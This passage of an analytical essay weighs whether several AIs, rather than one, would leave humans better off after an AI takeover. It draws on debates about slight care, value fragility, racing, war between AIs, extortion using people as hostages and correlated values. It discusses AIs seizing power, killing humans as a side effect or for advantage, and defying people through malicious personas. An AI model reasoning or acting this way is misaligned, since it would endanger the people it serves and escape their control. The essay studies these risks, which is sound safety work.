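Another objection is that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. One of Greenblatt's critics gives the example of someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. This person spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy of a hundred billion stars, and an AI that cared slightly about humans might still prefer the galaxy to sparing them.

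The AI that scores points for stars would give up as many as eight million of them to save eight billion people, so whether everyone lives depends on how many stars it would lose to the delay. If it would lose a galaxy, that would be more than 12,000 times its limit, and everyone would die.

Another commenter estimated how much computing an AI would give up by keeping one person alive in a biological body for one second, allowing 100 times the person's weight in supporting material. If that much matter were turned into efficient computers, it could do as much computing in that second as all of today's computers would do in three billion years. The estimate is rough, but it shows why an AI might think it was giving up a lot to keep humans alive, even if they took up a minute share of its resources.

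Greenblatt replied that by slight care he means being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however much those resources could achieve. He accepts that an AI that cares only about how matter is ultimately arranged wouldn't spare anyone, but he doesn't think advanced minds have to be like that. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. If humans met aliens who wanted to go on living on their own planet, he doubts the humans would destroy them to build computers.

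His critic replied that ignoring how much a billionth could achieve is a human quirk, and that training for greater ability would probably remove it. Nobody has evidence about how AIs with that much power would weigh such choices. This makes Greenblatt's 85% harder to accept, because an AI could care about humans in every ordinary sense and still not meet his definition.

### AIs in a hurry and AIs that never get round to it

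Greenblatt gives a 20% chance that a small motivation to spare humans isn't enough, partly because AIs might be impatient. Suppose an AI values everything 10% less for each year it has to wait. It would lose nearly 1% of the total value by waiting a month, almost nine million times the billionth that a patient AI would lose. Only an AI that cared a great deal about humans would accept that loss. Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, since a takeover takes time and they would be more willing to accept a deal from humans. But even a patient AI might hurry if it were racing a rival.

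An AI might also want people to survive and never do anything about it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never act on extremely small priorities unrelated to their other work, even when doing so would take few resources. Just deciding to act and making arrangements can take more effort than the goal seems worth. He thinks AIs running an enormous industrial expansion might be better at acting on such priorities. Humans would be hard to overlook, since the AI would have just taken the world from them. The greater danger is probably that too many other small projects would compete for the same resources.

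### Levin's more divided forecast

John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt in 2026, thinks that either relatively few people will die or nearly everyone will. He argues that industry could kill billions as a side effect only if an AI cared enough about people to take power without killing them, but too little to mind killing them afterwards. He adds that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back and either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them.

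He adds that defences tend to work until they suddenly collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army protects civilians until it loses. He also compares a takeover to plane crashes. About half of the airliner accidents that kill anyone kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill about half. The comparison is loose, but it helps explain why he thinks outcomes in the middle are unlikely.

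His point about resistance applies more strongly to a sudden grab for power than to a gradual one. Greenblatt told another commenter that an AI that builds up control over time may gain little by killing people, because early killings would provoke a stronger response. By the time the oceans were at risk, people might be unable to fight back.

Levin also questions whether a rogue AI would weigh tradeoffs carefully at all. When today's AIs defy people, he writes, they have usually slipped into a delusional or consciously malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly set back its own goals, and it wouldn't hold back just because sparing them would take few resources.

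Across all futures, including those without a takeover, Levin gives a 29% chance that humanity dies out or survives only as a tiny, powerless remnant. He gives an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. In a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

Levin doesn't show how he gets 89%, but the figure matches a simple calculation that leaves out the 63% and assumes that on average half of people die in the middle group. The expected toll is then 33 out of 37, or 89%. If that is how he worked it out, he counted no takeovers in which the AIs spare almost everyone. Christiano and Greenblatt expect slight care to make such takeovers possible, so the 89% would be based on the assumption that they are wrong and couldn't be evidence for it.

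## The case that adding AIs changes nothing

Slight care for people protects them only if some AI has it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AIs built with present methods will almost never care about people in a way that leaves them well off, so building more AIs does not help humanity. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they describe the right kind of care as an exceptionally narrow target and say that developers are nowhere near able to hit it even one time in ten.

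They don't say how often training would hit it. Suppose each AI has a one-in-a-million chance of caring in the right way. With a thousand AIs whose values are independent, the chance that at least one does is about a thousand times higher, but still only about 0.1%. Similarly, a thousand people guessing randomly at a long password are still very unlikely to get in.

But the conclusion holds only if $p$ is tiny, not just somewhat below 10%. At 1%, a hundred AIs would give people a better-than-even chance. For a thousand AIs to be useless, $p$ has to be far below one in a thousand. So the reason developers can't hit the target matters more than the fact that they can't hit it one time in ten. Yudkowsky and Soares think that care for people has a complicated structure, and that nobody is close to knowing how to build it into an AI's drives.

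The economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases the reasoning behind this in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of the book. Knowing what evolution or training selected a mind to do is little help in predicting what it will want in new circumstances. Someone who knew only how evolution shaped humans could hardly have predicted that they would like ice cream and sucralose or use contraception. But the argument works only if even the broad features of an AI's values are unpredictable. If developers could predict the broad features but not the details, they could aim for ones that made some care for people likely, and $p$ would no longer be tiny.

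### How a little care could go wrong

Christiano and Greenblatt expect AIs to care a little about humans, not to have perfect values. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their supplement that alignment isn't a single scale, so acting nicely 95% of the time is different from having 95% of a nice person's values. They distinguish between giving an AI all of human values at a low weight and giving it only some of them.

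The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let $H$ stand for everything humans value, $A$ for the AI's other aims, and $w$ for a very small weight. An AI with all of human values at a low weight tries to maximise

$$A + wH$$

If the AI eventually runs out of ways to further $A$, it will use whatever resources are left to further $H$, however small $w$ is. If it instead had $H'$, which omits only the human liking for novelty, it would try to arrange the best possible day and repeat it forever. Raising $w$ wouldn't help, because $H'$ would still give no value to novelty. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to miss far more than one value. They don't expect this particular failure, because engineers who could capture every value but one could probably capture that one too.

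They also think an AI's other preferences would distort a small preference for human welfare. Just as some conservationists would still get rid of mosquitoes, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would still want to change some things about them. It would choose the way of keeping people around that best suited everything else it wanted.

Even an undistorted preference must be for something specific. Yudkowsky and Soares list ways an AI might interpret the phrase "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish that fits within a small budget of energy and matter, including someone's wish for the end of humanity. It might build people a small world and satisfy their spite and desire for revenge along with their kinder wishes. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much they came to hate those values. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest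 that such readings rarely occur to us because we are used to dealing with other humans, who share most of our values.

They doubt that an AI would acquire this preference. They suspect that picking up concerns from whatever one hears about is a human quirk, perhaps a product of peer pressure and tribal life. An AI that did it indiscriminately would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven, since people write about both. They also mostly expect any such preference to disappear once the AI starts to reflect on its values and modify itself.

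Yudkowsky and Soares concede that developers wouldn't have to list every human value and give each the right weight, because an AI could in principle have the single aim of doing what people mean. They think humanity might one day manage to build such an AI, though not with present techniques, which grow AIs instead of designing them. But if one aim can stand in for the whole list, the complexity of human values doesn't show how rarely AIs will care about people. That depends on how readily training produces that aim, or something close enough to it.

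### Value fragility

Much of this rests on an older claim from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the values shaping it are inherited from humans, reliably and in detail. He hoped for roughly a galaxy full of strange beings with goals he couldn't understand, but he expected a future without that inheritance to be dull. A mind might have every human feeling but not care whether the feelings were about anything real, and so spend eternity feeling that it had made discoveries or helped friends without doing either. Another might make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them.

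The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) states the claim more generally in *Value fragility and AI takeover*. Value fragility is the claim that if two agents' values differ slightly, even after each has thought them through, a future optimised very hard for one agent's values will by default be worth little by the other's.

The usual argument is that two standards can agree closely over a familiar range of options but disagree over a much larger one. Among wild fruits, sweetness is a good guide to calories. But a chemist who can make any substance and cares only about sweetness may end up with sucralose, which is hundreds of times sweeter than sugar and has almost no calories. Similarly, the best possible future according to slightly wrong values may be no better, according to the right values, than a random arrangement of matter.

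This argument applies to people too, because no two people have exactly the same values. If slight differences in values were always enough to ruin a future, your neighbour's ideal future would be nearly worthless to you. In a later essay on the book, Carlsmith says that anyone who finds this implausible should ask what makes AIs different. He notes one possible answer, which is that AIs differ from humans much more than humans differ from one another. That seems right, but then the size of the difference matters, and nobody has worked out how large it must be to ruin a future.

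Yudkowsky now relies less on fragility. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he explains that the book puts little emphasis on the old thesis because present technology is too crude to produce such a near miss. He expects an AI to get some values roughly right in training but to want something very different outside it from what its developers hoped. So even if near misses turned out to be harmless, he could still argue that all thousand AIs would have values far from the intended ones.

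### A universe of office supplies

Carlsmith then asks whether having many AIs makes value fragility less of a problem. In his multipolar version of the fragility claim, many agents shape the future, and each has values at least slightly different from yours. This assumption excludes the possibility that one of a thousand AIs happens to share your values exactly. According to this claim, the future these agents produce together will still be worth very little to you.

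He describes two ways this could happen. The AIs might make so many bargains that they end up acting as one agent with blended values, which is the same as having a single AI. Or they might divide the universe and each optimise its own part. The standard example of a worthless goal is making as many paperclips as possible. With many AIs, one might make paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, and anyone who thinks a universe of paperclips is worthless would find this mixture no better.

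Carlsmith doesn't claim either of these would happen, and he thinks both need evidence. But he has no strong explanation for why multipolarity would help if none of the AIs had your values. Perhaps rivals would stop each AI from going to extremes. If an AI ruins things only when it goes from getting 90% of what it could possibly want to getting 99.9999%, then competitors that hold it below 90% might protect everyone else. But he couldn't think of a convincing example, and an AI with rivals still does the best it can with the options it has. Or perhaps AIs living side by side would produce something healthier than any would alone, as ecosystems seem to. He thinks this is worth exploring, but he can't say why the result would be better for someone whose values none of the AIs share.

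One reader answered that a completely selfish person has very different aims from everyone else, who together are billions of times more powerful. Yet other people usually let the selfish person keep some property and freedom, because of laws, moral norms and respect for others. So the powerful don't always dispossess those whose values they don't share. But people uphold these laws partly because the laws also protect them, and partly because they care about strangers. AIs that had taken over wouldn't need protection from humans, and Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that they would care about strangers.

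Carlsmith's own doubts about fragility give more reason for hope. He worries that the paperclip example makes the conclusion look too easy, since paperclips differ far more than slightly from what humans value. He suggests imagining AIs that try to be helpful, harmless and honest, as many developers intend, but have slightly wrong ideas of what those words mean. Such an AI might behave acceptably in a wide range of situations, and it is unclear how hard it would have to optimise before its behaviour became disastrous. A universe divided among a thousand AIs of this kind could be much better for people than one divided among AIs that make paperclips.

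AIs might also optimise less hard than the argument assumes. Carlsmith points out that an AI could get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources, or care about how it acts as well as about what results. Milder optimisation would leave more room for agreement between agents whose values differ slightly. But an AI that only wanted paperclips would still produce nothing that people value, even if it optimised mildly.

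In his later essay, Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong long-term goals, optimised extremely hard, would lead to a world nearly worthless to humans. He doubts that the same holds for an AI's restraints on its own actions. He imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Two honest people may disagree about unusual cases too, and you might still trust both not to lie to you. A restraint works more like a filter than a goal, since the AI rejects options that break it and chooses among the rest by other criteria. Carlsmith compares this filtering to recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph, which probably takes a less exact idea of cats than producing the most catlike image possible.

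He is writing about AIs that follow instructions and don't seize power. But if the reasoning is right, it should also apply to an AI that has taken over and has a rule against killing people. A slightly wrong version of the rule would still forbid most killing. But an AI pursuing other goals hard might look for whatever the rule allowed. For instance, it might sterilise everyone and wait for them to die out.

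### Does bare survival need such exact values?

Value fragility is a claim about how good the future would be compared with how good it could have been. Suppose the AIs fill every other galaxy with staples and leave eight billion people living on Earth. Almost all the value Yudkowsky hoped for would be lost, but those people would still be alive. So people could survive even if value fragility is true. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale for humanity to end up in a terrarium when it could have filled the stars, but they argue separately that a terrarium of happy humans is unlikely.

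Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples suggest that survival is the easier target. The supplement lists seven ways of misreading "free people getting what they want". Only the unguarded wishes clearly lead to extinction. In four others, at least some people go on living, though in cruel, stunted or manipulated societies. In the nematode paradise, what happens to humans is unclear, and in the simulation, survival depends on whether a copy of your brain counts as you. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the proportions aren't probabilities.

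An AI could also care about how humans live without wanting humans to exist. In the discussion beneath Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), one participant says they like chickens, wish them well, and would spend a large fraction of their resources to end factory farming, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. An AI that felt this way about humans might treat living people kindly but let humanity die out, or replace humans with something it liked better.

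Arguing with Christiano in the same discussion, Soares granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak beings "in precisely the right way", there would be a decent chance that people now alive would enjoy their future. But he objected to the assumption that an AI would do it in the right way. He asked whether an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

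He also doubted that humans have the kind of care that Christiano attributed to them. Soares might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but he would rather spend the $5 on satisfying them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship. This is a better objection to the argument from slight care than one about the amount of resources involved, since an AI that was happy to use a billionth of its resources on humans might still prefer to use that billionth on improved humans.

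Christiano thought this misdescribed how ordinary people help others. In his view, if the creatures you are trying to help hate what you propose, you try something else. Most people would ask them, learn that they don't want to die, and not kill them. Soares replied that the trouble might come more gradually, because people could agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, especially if they got power before they had the wisdom to use it. Another participant wondered why anyone worried about this wouldn't simply leave the weaker beings alone.

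Christiano has the stronger argument about survival. Soares is right that good intentions don't stop people from ruining their lives by making foolish choices with an AI's help. But an AI can know that people don't want it to kill them without knowing what they would want after perfect reflection.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave a different reason why care might not last. An AI that thought for long enough might stop caring about actual humans and start caring about some ideal version of them that we wouldn't recognise. He compared this to the loss of belief in gods. Someone from an earlier age might have been shocked that people today do nothing for the gods, but people today don't feel that they became heartless, only that the idea of gods stopped making sense to them. A participant answered that an AI with any kindness would avoid changing itself in ways it could predict would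 horrify it. Habryka replied that the change might horrify us without horrifying the AI. Unlike the argument about narrow targets, his applies even to an AI that begins by caring in the right way.

An AI that cares slightly about humans might also be slightly cruel to them. One participant asked why an AI with a trillionth of its values devoted to protecting weak beings couldn't have another trillionth devoted to enjoying power over them. The participant thought they might prefer an AI that just killed everyone. Christiano agreed that an AI's wishes for humans could conflict with ours, and said he was arguing only against the idea that AIs would be completely indifferent.

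By the end, Soares was somewhat more inclined to think that a random misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them, and he thought Christiano's argument supported giving this at least a one-in-a-thousand chance. If each AI independently had that chance, the probability that at least one kept people around would be only 1% with ten AIs, but 63% with a thousand. Many of the survivors might be so altered that Greenblatt would count them as dead.

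Earlier, though, Soares had guessed that AIs' odd forms of care would mostly leave people dead, and said he wasn't sure he would be more than 90% confident of that. This doubt is about AIs in general, and it changes the calculation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no AI would keep people alive and a 10% chance that each AI has an independent one-in-ten chance of doing so. The chance that people are kept alive is then 1% with one AI and 6.5% with ten, but it can't exceed 10% even with a million.

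## The case that more AIs make things worse for humans

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, extra AIs don't help people, but they don't necessarily hurt them either. Other critics think extra AIs would be dangerous. Each new AI might protect people, but it might also want them dead or gain by killing them, and one such AI could be enough to kill everyone.

Wentworth made a similar point about safeguards in the discussion beneath *Godzilla Strategies*. A reader had argued that each added safeguard makes it less likely that all of them fail, provided they don't all fail in the same way. Wentworth answered that this holds only for safeguards that can't themselves cause a failure. An added AI might cause one, unlike a smoke alarm, which won't start a fire.

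### Best efforts and weakest links

A public good is something that everyone in a group benefits from, whoever provides it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of what the members contribute. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. If $x_i$ is what member $i$ contributes and $X$ is what the group ends up with, then

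$$X_{\text{best shot}} = \max(x_1,\dots,x_N) \qquad X_{\text{weakest link}} = \min(x_1,\dots,x_N)$$

When ten laboratories look for a cure, only one has to succeed, so an eleventh can only make a cure likelier. Adding participants has the opposite effect when all of them have to succeed. If ten landowners each build one stretch of a sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest stretch, so an eleventh landowner with another stretch to build can only make a flood likelier.

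Having more AIs is most dangerous for humans where one AI can do harm that no other can undo. Avoiding an engineered pandemic is a weakest-link good if nobody can contain the disease, because every AI able to release one has to refrain. If one AI could immunise everyone within hours, protecting people from a pandemic would instead be a best-shot good. Reviving people later is close to a best-shot good too, since one AI with good enough records might manage it alone. Keeping the Earth cool follows the traditional rule of adding up contributions, because each AI's industry produces heat.

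Hirshleifer showed that groups come closer to providing enough of a weakest-link good than the traditional theory predicts, and fall further short with a best-shot good. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this in experiments where people made their choices in turn. Someone whose stretch of flood wall will decide whether the town drowns has a good reason to build it properly. Hirshleifer thought this explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour.

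But that reason applies only to someone who would suffer if the wall failed. An indifferent AI loses nothing when people die, so it has no such motive to be careful. The result for best-shot goods is also discouraging, since several caring AIs might each wait for another to protect people. That seems a smaller worry, because capable AIs could agree on which of them will protect people.

### An example with a best number of AIs

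Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of caring about people enough to protect them and a 5% chance of being a destroyer that nothing can stop. The remaining 85% of the time it is neither. These figures are purely illustrative. Suppose also that the AIs' values are independent, and that people survive only if at least one AI cares and none is a destroyer. The chance that there is no destroyer is $0.95^N$. Subtracting the cases in which every AI is neither gives

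$$P(\text{survival}) = 0.95^N - 0.85^N$$

The table shows the result, along with what happens if the other AIs can stop destroyers.

| Number of AIs | Nobody can stop a destroyer | Others stop each destroyer nine times in ten | Others always stop destroyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 62% | 65% |
| 20 | 32% | 80% | 88% |
| 50 | 8% | 77% | over 99% |

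If nobody can stop a destroyer, the best number of AIs is ten. With fifty, at least one almost certainly cares about people, but there is a 92% chance that at least one is a destroyer.

The best number of AIs is smaller if each is more likely to care. Suppose the chance of caring were Greenblatt's 85% and the chance of being a destroyer were still 5%. One AI would give people an 85% chance of being protected, two would give them 89% and ten only 60%. So for people who think that slight care is common and sufficient, adding more AIs could help a little but could also greatly reduce the chance of protection.

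The risk to humans grows with time as well as with the number of AIs. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers superintelligences that a few governments still control. It concludes that people could survive a handful of them, but not indefinitely, unless the AIs find ways to coordinate that no human has thought of. If each of five AIs had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, the chance of avoiding one would be 61% over ten years but only 8% over fifty.

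### Whether other AIs would stop a destroyer

If the other AIs have a 90% chance of stopping each destroyer, the number of AIs that gives people the best chance of survival rises from ten to 29, and that chance is 82%. With a thousand AIs, the chance of survival falls below 1%, because a few destroyers would get through. Having many AIs is safe only if destroyers become easier to stop as the number of AIs grows.

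Whether more AIs make things worse for humans depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on cybersecurity research. When both sides invest little, the attacker has the advantage because it needs only one weakness that the defender hasn't found. With enough investment, the defender can find and fix nearly all its weaknesses. If this also holds for conflict between AIs, destructive AIs would be hardest to stop early on, before the others have built up their defences. It is less clear whether this applies to attacks on people, because nobody can fix weaknesses in the human body as quickly as weaknesses in software.

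The other AIs also need a reason to intervene. Like the rivals in Brin's proposal, they might punish attacks on one another but not on people. If an AI released a virus that harmed only humans, AIs that didn't care about people would still have a reason to stop it if they relied on human workers, but not if their factories were fully automated.

Differing aims might also make it hard for destructive AIs to join forces, but if so, they would also make it harder for the other AIs to unite against a destructive one. A LessWrong commenter imagines one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants coat hangers, and expects them to fight over the wire. The commenter admits, however, that opposed powers sometimes ally for a while, as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did. The two AIs could also avoid a fight by dividing the wire.

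The LessWrong answer about having some caring AIs in the ruling coalition raised a longer-term problem. The more AIs there are, the harder it may be for them to agree to stop anyone from building new ones. A later AI could then defeat the first generation, including any that cared about people. The answer also warned that rushing to deploy more AIs leaves less time to make the leading ones safe. If the rush cut each AI's chance of caring from 10% to 2%, ten AIs would be no more likely to include one that cared about people than two carefully built ones.

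### When killing people pays

In the example, each AI has the same 5% chance of being a destroyer, however many rivals it has. In practice that chance might rise with the number of AIs. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt points out that an AI that gained only part of the world's power would still face some threat from people, and might kill most of them to keep what it had.

Ten AIs that each hold a tenth of the world's power are all in that position. If having rivals raised each AI's chance of being an unstoppable destroyer from 5% to 10%, the chance of survival with ten AIs would fall from 40% to 24%. The additional destroyers could all be indifferent AIs that would have left people alone if they had been strong enough to ignore them.

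Greenblatt also mentions that an AI might spare people to keep some of them as allies for a time. Rivalry between AIs could strengthen this motive. A commenter on *Godzilla Strategies* pointed out that weaker parties often do better when stronger ones compete for their support. Customers benefit from a choice of companies, politicians who face elections treat voters better, and small states gain when several superpowers want them as allies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that people could keep some influence as part of a coalition, even if most AIs were unaligned.

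Wentworth replied that in a fight between Godzillas, humans are like an annoying fly. Their help might give one side a tiny advantage, but probably not enough to make up for the trouble of not stepping on them. Another reader added that competition can lead the powerful to exploit the weak more ruthlessly, and that it helps the weak only if they can choose between would-be patrons.

Both sides could be right at different times. While AIs still rely on people to run mines and power stations, an AI with human allies has an advantage over one without them. But the industrial growth that makes AIs dangerous to people also makes human labour less valuable, so people would lose this protection at about the time they needed it most.

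### Racing

Greenblatt thinks even AIs with a small motivation to spare people might not do so if they were in an industrial race they couldn't agree to slow down. An AI that protected people would then risk losing a substantial share of its resources to its rivals. Christiano likewise says that building a couple of days faster makes almost no difference to what the AIs eventually get as a group, but could give one of them a much larger share.

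Suppose ten equal AIs each double their industry every year, and one pauses its growth for a month to move people into shelters. When it resumes, each rival is 6% larger than it is. If the ten later divide the rest of the universe in proportion to their industry, the AI that paused will get a share about 5% smaller than if it had kept growing. If all ten had paused together, their shares wouldn't have changed, and each would have lost only the fraction that the whole group loses by waiting a month, which Greenblatt puts at well under a billionth.

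An AI that pauses alone therefore loses at least fifty million times as much as one that pauses with the others. An AI willing to give up a thousandth of its resources for people would join a common pause but would never pause alone. If industry doubled every month instead of every year, an AI that paused alone would lose nearly half its share.

One AI's lack of ambition also protects people less when it shares the world with other AIs. Greenblatt notes that an AI might not want rapid growth, perhaps because it dislikes change. If a single ruling AI has an even chance of not wanting it, people have an even chance of avoiding an industrial explosion. With ten AIs, all ten must not want rapid growth, unless some can stop the rest. If their preferences are independent, the chance of all ten not wanting it is about one in a thousand. Greenblatt doesn't think this changes his overall forecast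 much, since even an AI that doesn't want to expand quickly could kill people through its other activities.

The AIs as a group gain almost nothing from a race, so they have good reason to agree to end it. Even AIs indifferent to people could accept a pause if each lost only a billionth of what it would otherwise get, especially if an AI that cared about people offered something in return. But they would have to agree early and be able to verify that everyone was complying.

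### War between AIs

Christiano's main worry about rivalry between AIs is war. An AI at war might seize land or energy that people depend on, because even a small, temporary advantage could decide the outcome. Soares doubts that AIs would fight long wars over resources, since he expects one of them to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

More AIs make a quick victory less likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that as more projects build advanced AIs, the lag between the first AI and the second shrinks. In one of their examples, the average lag is half the time needed to prepare an attack, and a defence takes a tenth as long to prepare as an attack. The chance that one AI eliminates the other is then only about 0.3%. That makes an AI that cares about humans more likely to survive, but it also creates the conditions for the long and pointless warfare that they fear. They accept that if such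 warfare were likely enough, people might be safer gambling once on a single AI.

How likely a fatal war must be to make a single AI the safer choice depends on how likely that AI is to be aligned. Suppose that with many AIs, people survive unless a war kills them. If the single AI would have a 10% chance of being aligned, people should prefer many AIs unless the chance of a fatal war is above 90%. If it would have a 60% chance, they should prefer the single AI if the chance of a fatal war is above 40%. The danger of war is therefore a much stronger argument against having many AIs for people who think developers can probably align one AI than for those who think they can't.

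Wentworth thinks plans to restrain one AI with another are brittle. He compares them to a plan to protect Tokyo by sending Godzilla to fight Mega-Godzilla. Even if the mayor can't find a flaw in the plan, he shouldn't conclude that the city will be safe, because something will happen that nobody planned for, and then one or two monsters will be loose.

Several readers objected that engineers routinely build reliable systems out of unreliable parts, for example by storing several copies of the same data. Wentworth answered that data storage rests on an exact theory of errors and how to correct them, and that no comparable theory exists for AIs. Another reader said it was surely better to have Godzilla fighting Mega-Godzilla than to leave Mega-Godzilla unchallenged, which is true if Mega-Godzilla is already attacking the city but isn't a reason to create more monsters beforehand. Wentworth's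 remark about not stepping on people also applies to the fighting itself, because an AI that tries to spare bystanders has fewer ways to attack and more to defend than one that doesn't.

AIs may nevertheless be better than people at avoiding war. Jesse Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, explains why rational agents fight even when another outcome would be better for all of them. They may hide how strong they are or how willing they are to fight. They may be unable to make binding promises; a country might, for example, attack a growing neighbour now because the neighbour can't guarantee restraint later. Or each may commit to a demand before learning what the other has committed to, and the demands may be incompatible.

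AIs could deal with secrecy by letting rivals inspect copies of them, and they could make a treaty binding by jointly building a successor AI whose goal is to carry it out. But Clifton warns that early AIs might be able to start a destructive war well before they could do either. Designing an AI that rivals can inspect might also take so long that whoever tried it would fall behind. Even very capable AIs would still be in danger from clashing demands, although they could agree in advance on a fallback procedure for resolving them. So war seems most likely early on, while many people are still alive and living near the power stations and factories the AIs would be fighting over.

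Clifton's definition of a costly conflict counts only the fighters' own losses. AIs that are indifferent to people might fight over territory because they would lose little, even if the fight killed everyone living there. Two AIs that both cared about people could still fight over what to do for them. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that a breakdown in bargaining between several AIs is an existential risk in its own right, and that aligning each AI wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

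### People as hostages

An AI that cares about people gives other AIs a reason to threaten those people, which they wouldn't have if every AI were indifferent to humans. A LessWrong commenter argued that in a war, an unaligned AI could blackmail an aligned one by torturing as many people as possible, whereas the same AI without a rival might have kept people alive because they were useful. Greenblatt finds it unclear why anyone would want to harm a powerless group of humans, but he names threats as one possible reason and thinks they would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

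In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill discuss threats between groups with different moral views. In their example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

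How much an AI can lose to threats against people depends on how much it cares about them. An AI that owns a tenth of the world's resources but would give up only a billionth of its share for people would give up at most a ten-billionth of the world's resources as ransom. Few rivals would risk a conflict for so little. If the AI would give up half of what it owned, people would be far more valuable hostages. So threats are mainly a danger when an AI cares a great deal about people, which is also when people would otherwise have the most to gain.

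*Factors of extortion scenarios* shows how retaliation could discourage threats. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. She could gain twice what she risks, and if she pressed it, Bob would lose 20 times as much as she would. If Bob also had a button that destroyed $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he were certain to press it if she pressed hers, Alice would be risking $2,500 to gain $1,000. Bob's total loss would then be only 4.4 times hers.

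If several AIs cared about people, they could promise to retaliate together, so an extortionist would risk more. Many extortionists could be worse for people, since a caring AI couldn't meet all their demands and some might carry out their threats. But the caring AI would also have more reason to refuse them all, because each concession would encourage another demand.

A caring AI might try to avoid all threats by committing never to give in. If its rivals could verify this commitment by reading its code, they would gain nothing by threatening it. But a rival could commit first to carrying out its threats, leaving the caring AI to decide whether to give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no clear winner even when both can predict each other perfectly. Moorhouse and MacAskill are also unsure whether groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented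 threats, or whether such a system would last.

Clifton describes a way to make threats less harmful when they can't be prevented. Developers could give an AI a surrogate goal, such as preventing anyone from simulating clouds, and make it respond to threats against that goal exactly as it would to threats against people. An extortionist could then threaten to simulate clouds instead of threatening to hurt people, and if bargaining failed, carrying out the threat would harm no one. This would help only if the extortionist believed the AI would concede as much to prevent the clouds as to protect people.

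## Whether separately trained AIs have separate values

As one commenter on 142857's post noted, a 10% chance of alignment may mean that either all AIs will turn out aligned or none will. On that reading, the 10% is uncertainty about whether today's training methods produce aligned AIs. Similarly, if a cook gives an untried recipe a 10% chance of working, baking ten loaves from it won't raise her chance of a good loaf to 65%, as it would if each loaf had an independent 10% chance.

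The same doubt applies to AIs that care about people only slightly. Ten AIs give people ten separate chances of being protected only if what makes an AI care, or fail to care, differs from one AI to the next.

### What correlation does to the odds

Two AIs have correlated values if learning that one cares about people makes it likelier that the other does. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two AIs, running from 0 if they are independent to 1 if either all of them care or none do. If each AI has a chance $p$ of caring, then

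$$P(\text{second cares} \mid \text{first cares}) = p + \rho(1-p)$$

$$P(\text{second cares} \mid \text{first doesn't}) = p(1-\rho)$$

If each AI has a 10% chance of caring about humans ($p$) and the correlation between two AIs' caring ($\rho$) is 0.5, then one AI has a 55% chance of caring if the other does and a 5% chance if the other doesn't.

Going beyond two AIs takes a fuller model. A common choice, the beta-binomial model, assumes that training produces caring AIs at some fixed rate that nobody knows. Each AI is then a separate draw at that rate. Two numbers, $a$ and $b$, describe the uncertainty about the rate. Its average is $a/(a+b)$, which is the chance $p$ for any one AI, and the correlation between two AIs is $1/(a+b+1)$. Setting $a$ to 0.1 and $b$ to 0.9 gives a 10% chance and a correlation of 0.5. The chance that at least one of $N$ AIs cares is

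$$1-\prod_{i=0}^{N-1}\frac{b+i}{a+b+i}$$

The table shows this chance when each AI has a 10% chance of caring.

| Correlation | 1 AI | 10 AIs | 100 AIs | 1,000 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 52% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 26% | 41% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 13% | 15% | 17% |
| 1 (all or none) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten AIs are about as likely to include one that cares about people as three independent AIs are, and a hundred are about as likely as five. Adding more AIs helps little because each one that doesn't care is evidence that training rarely produces ones that do. If the first nine don't care, the tenth has only a 1% chance of caring.

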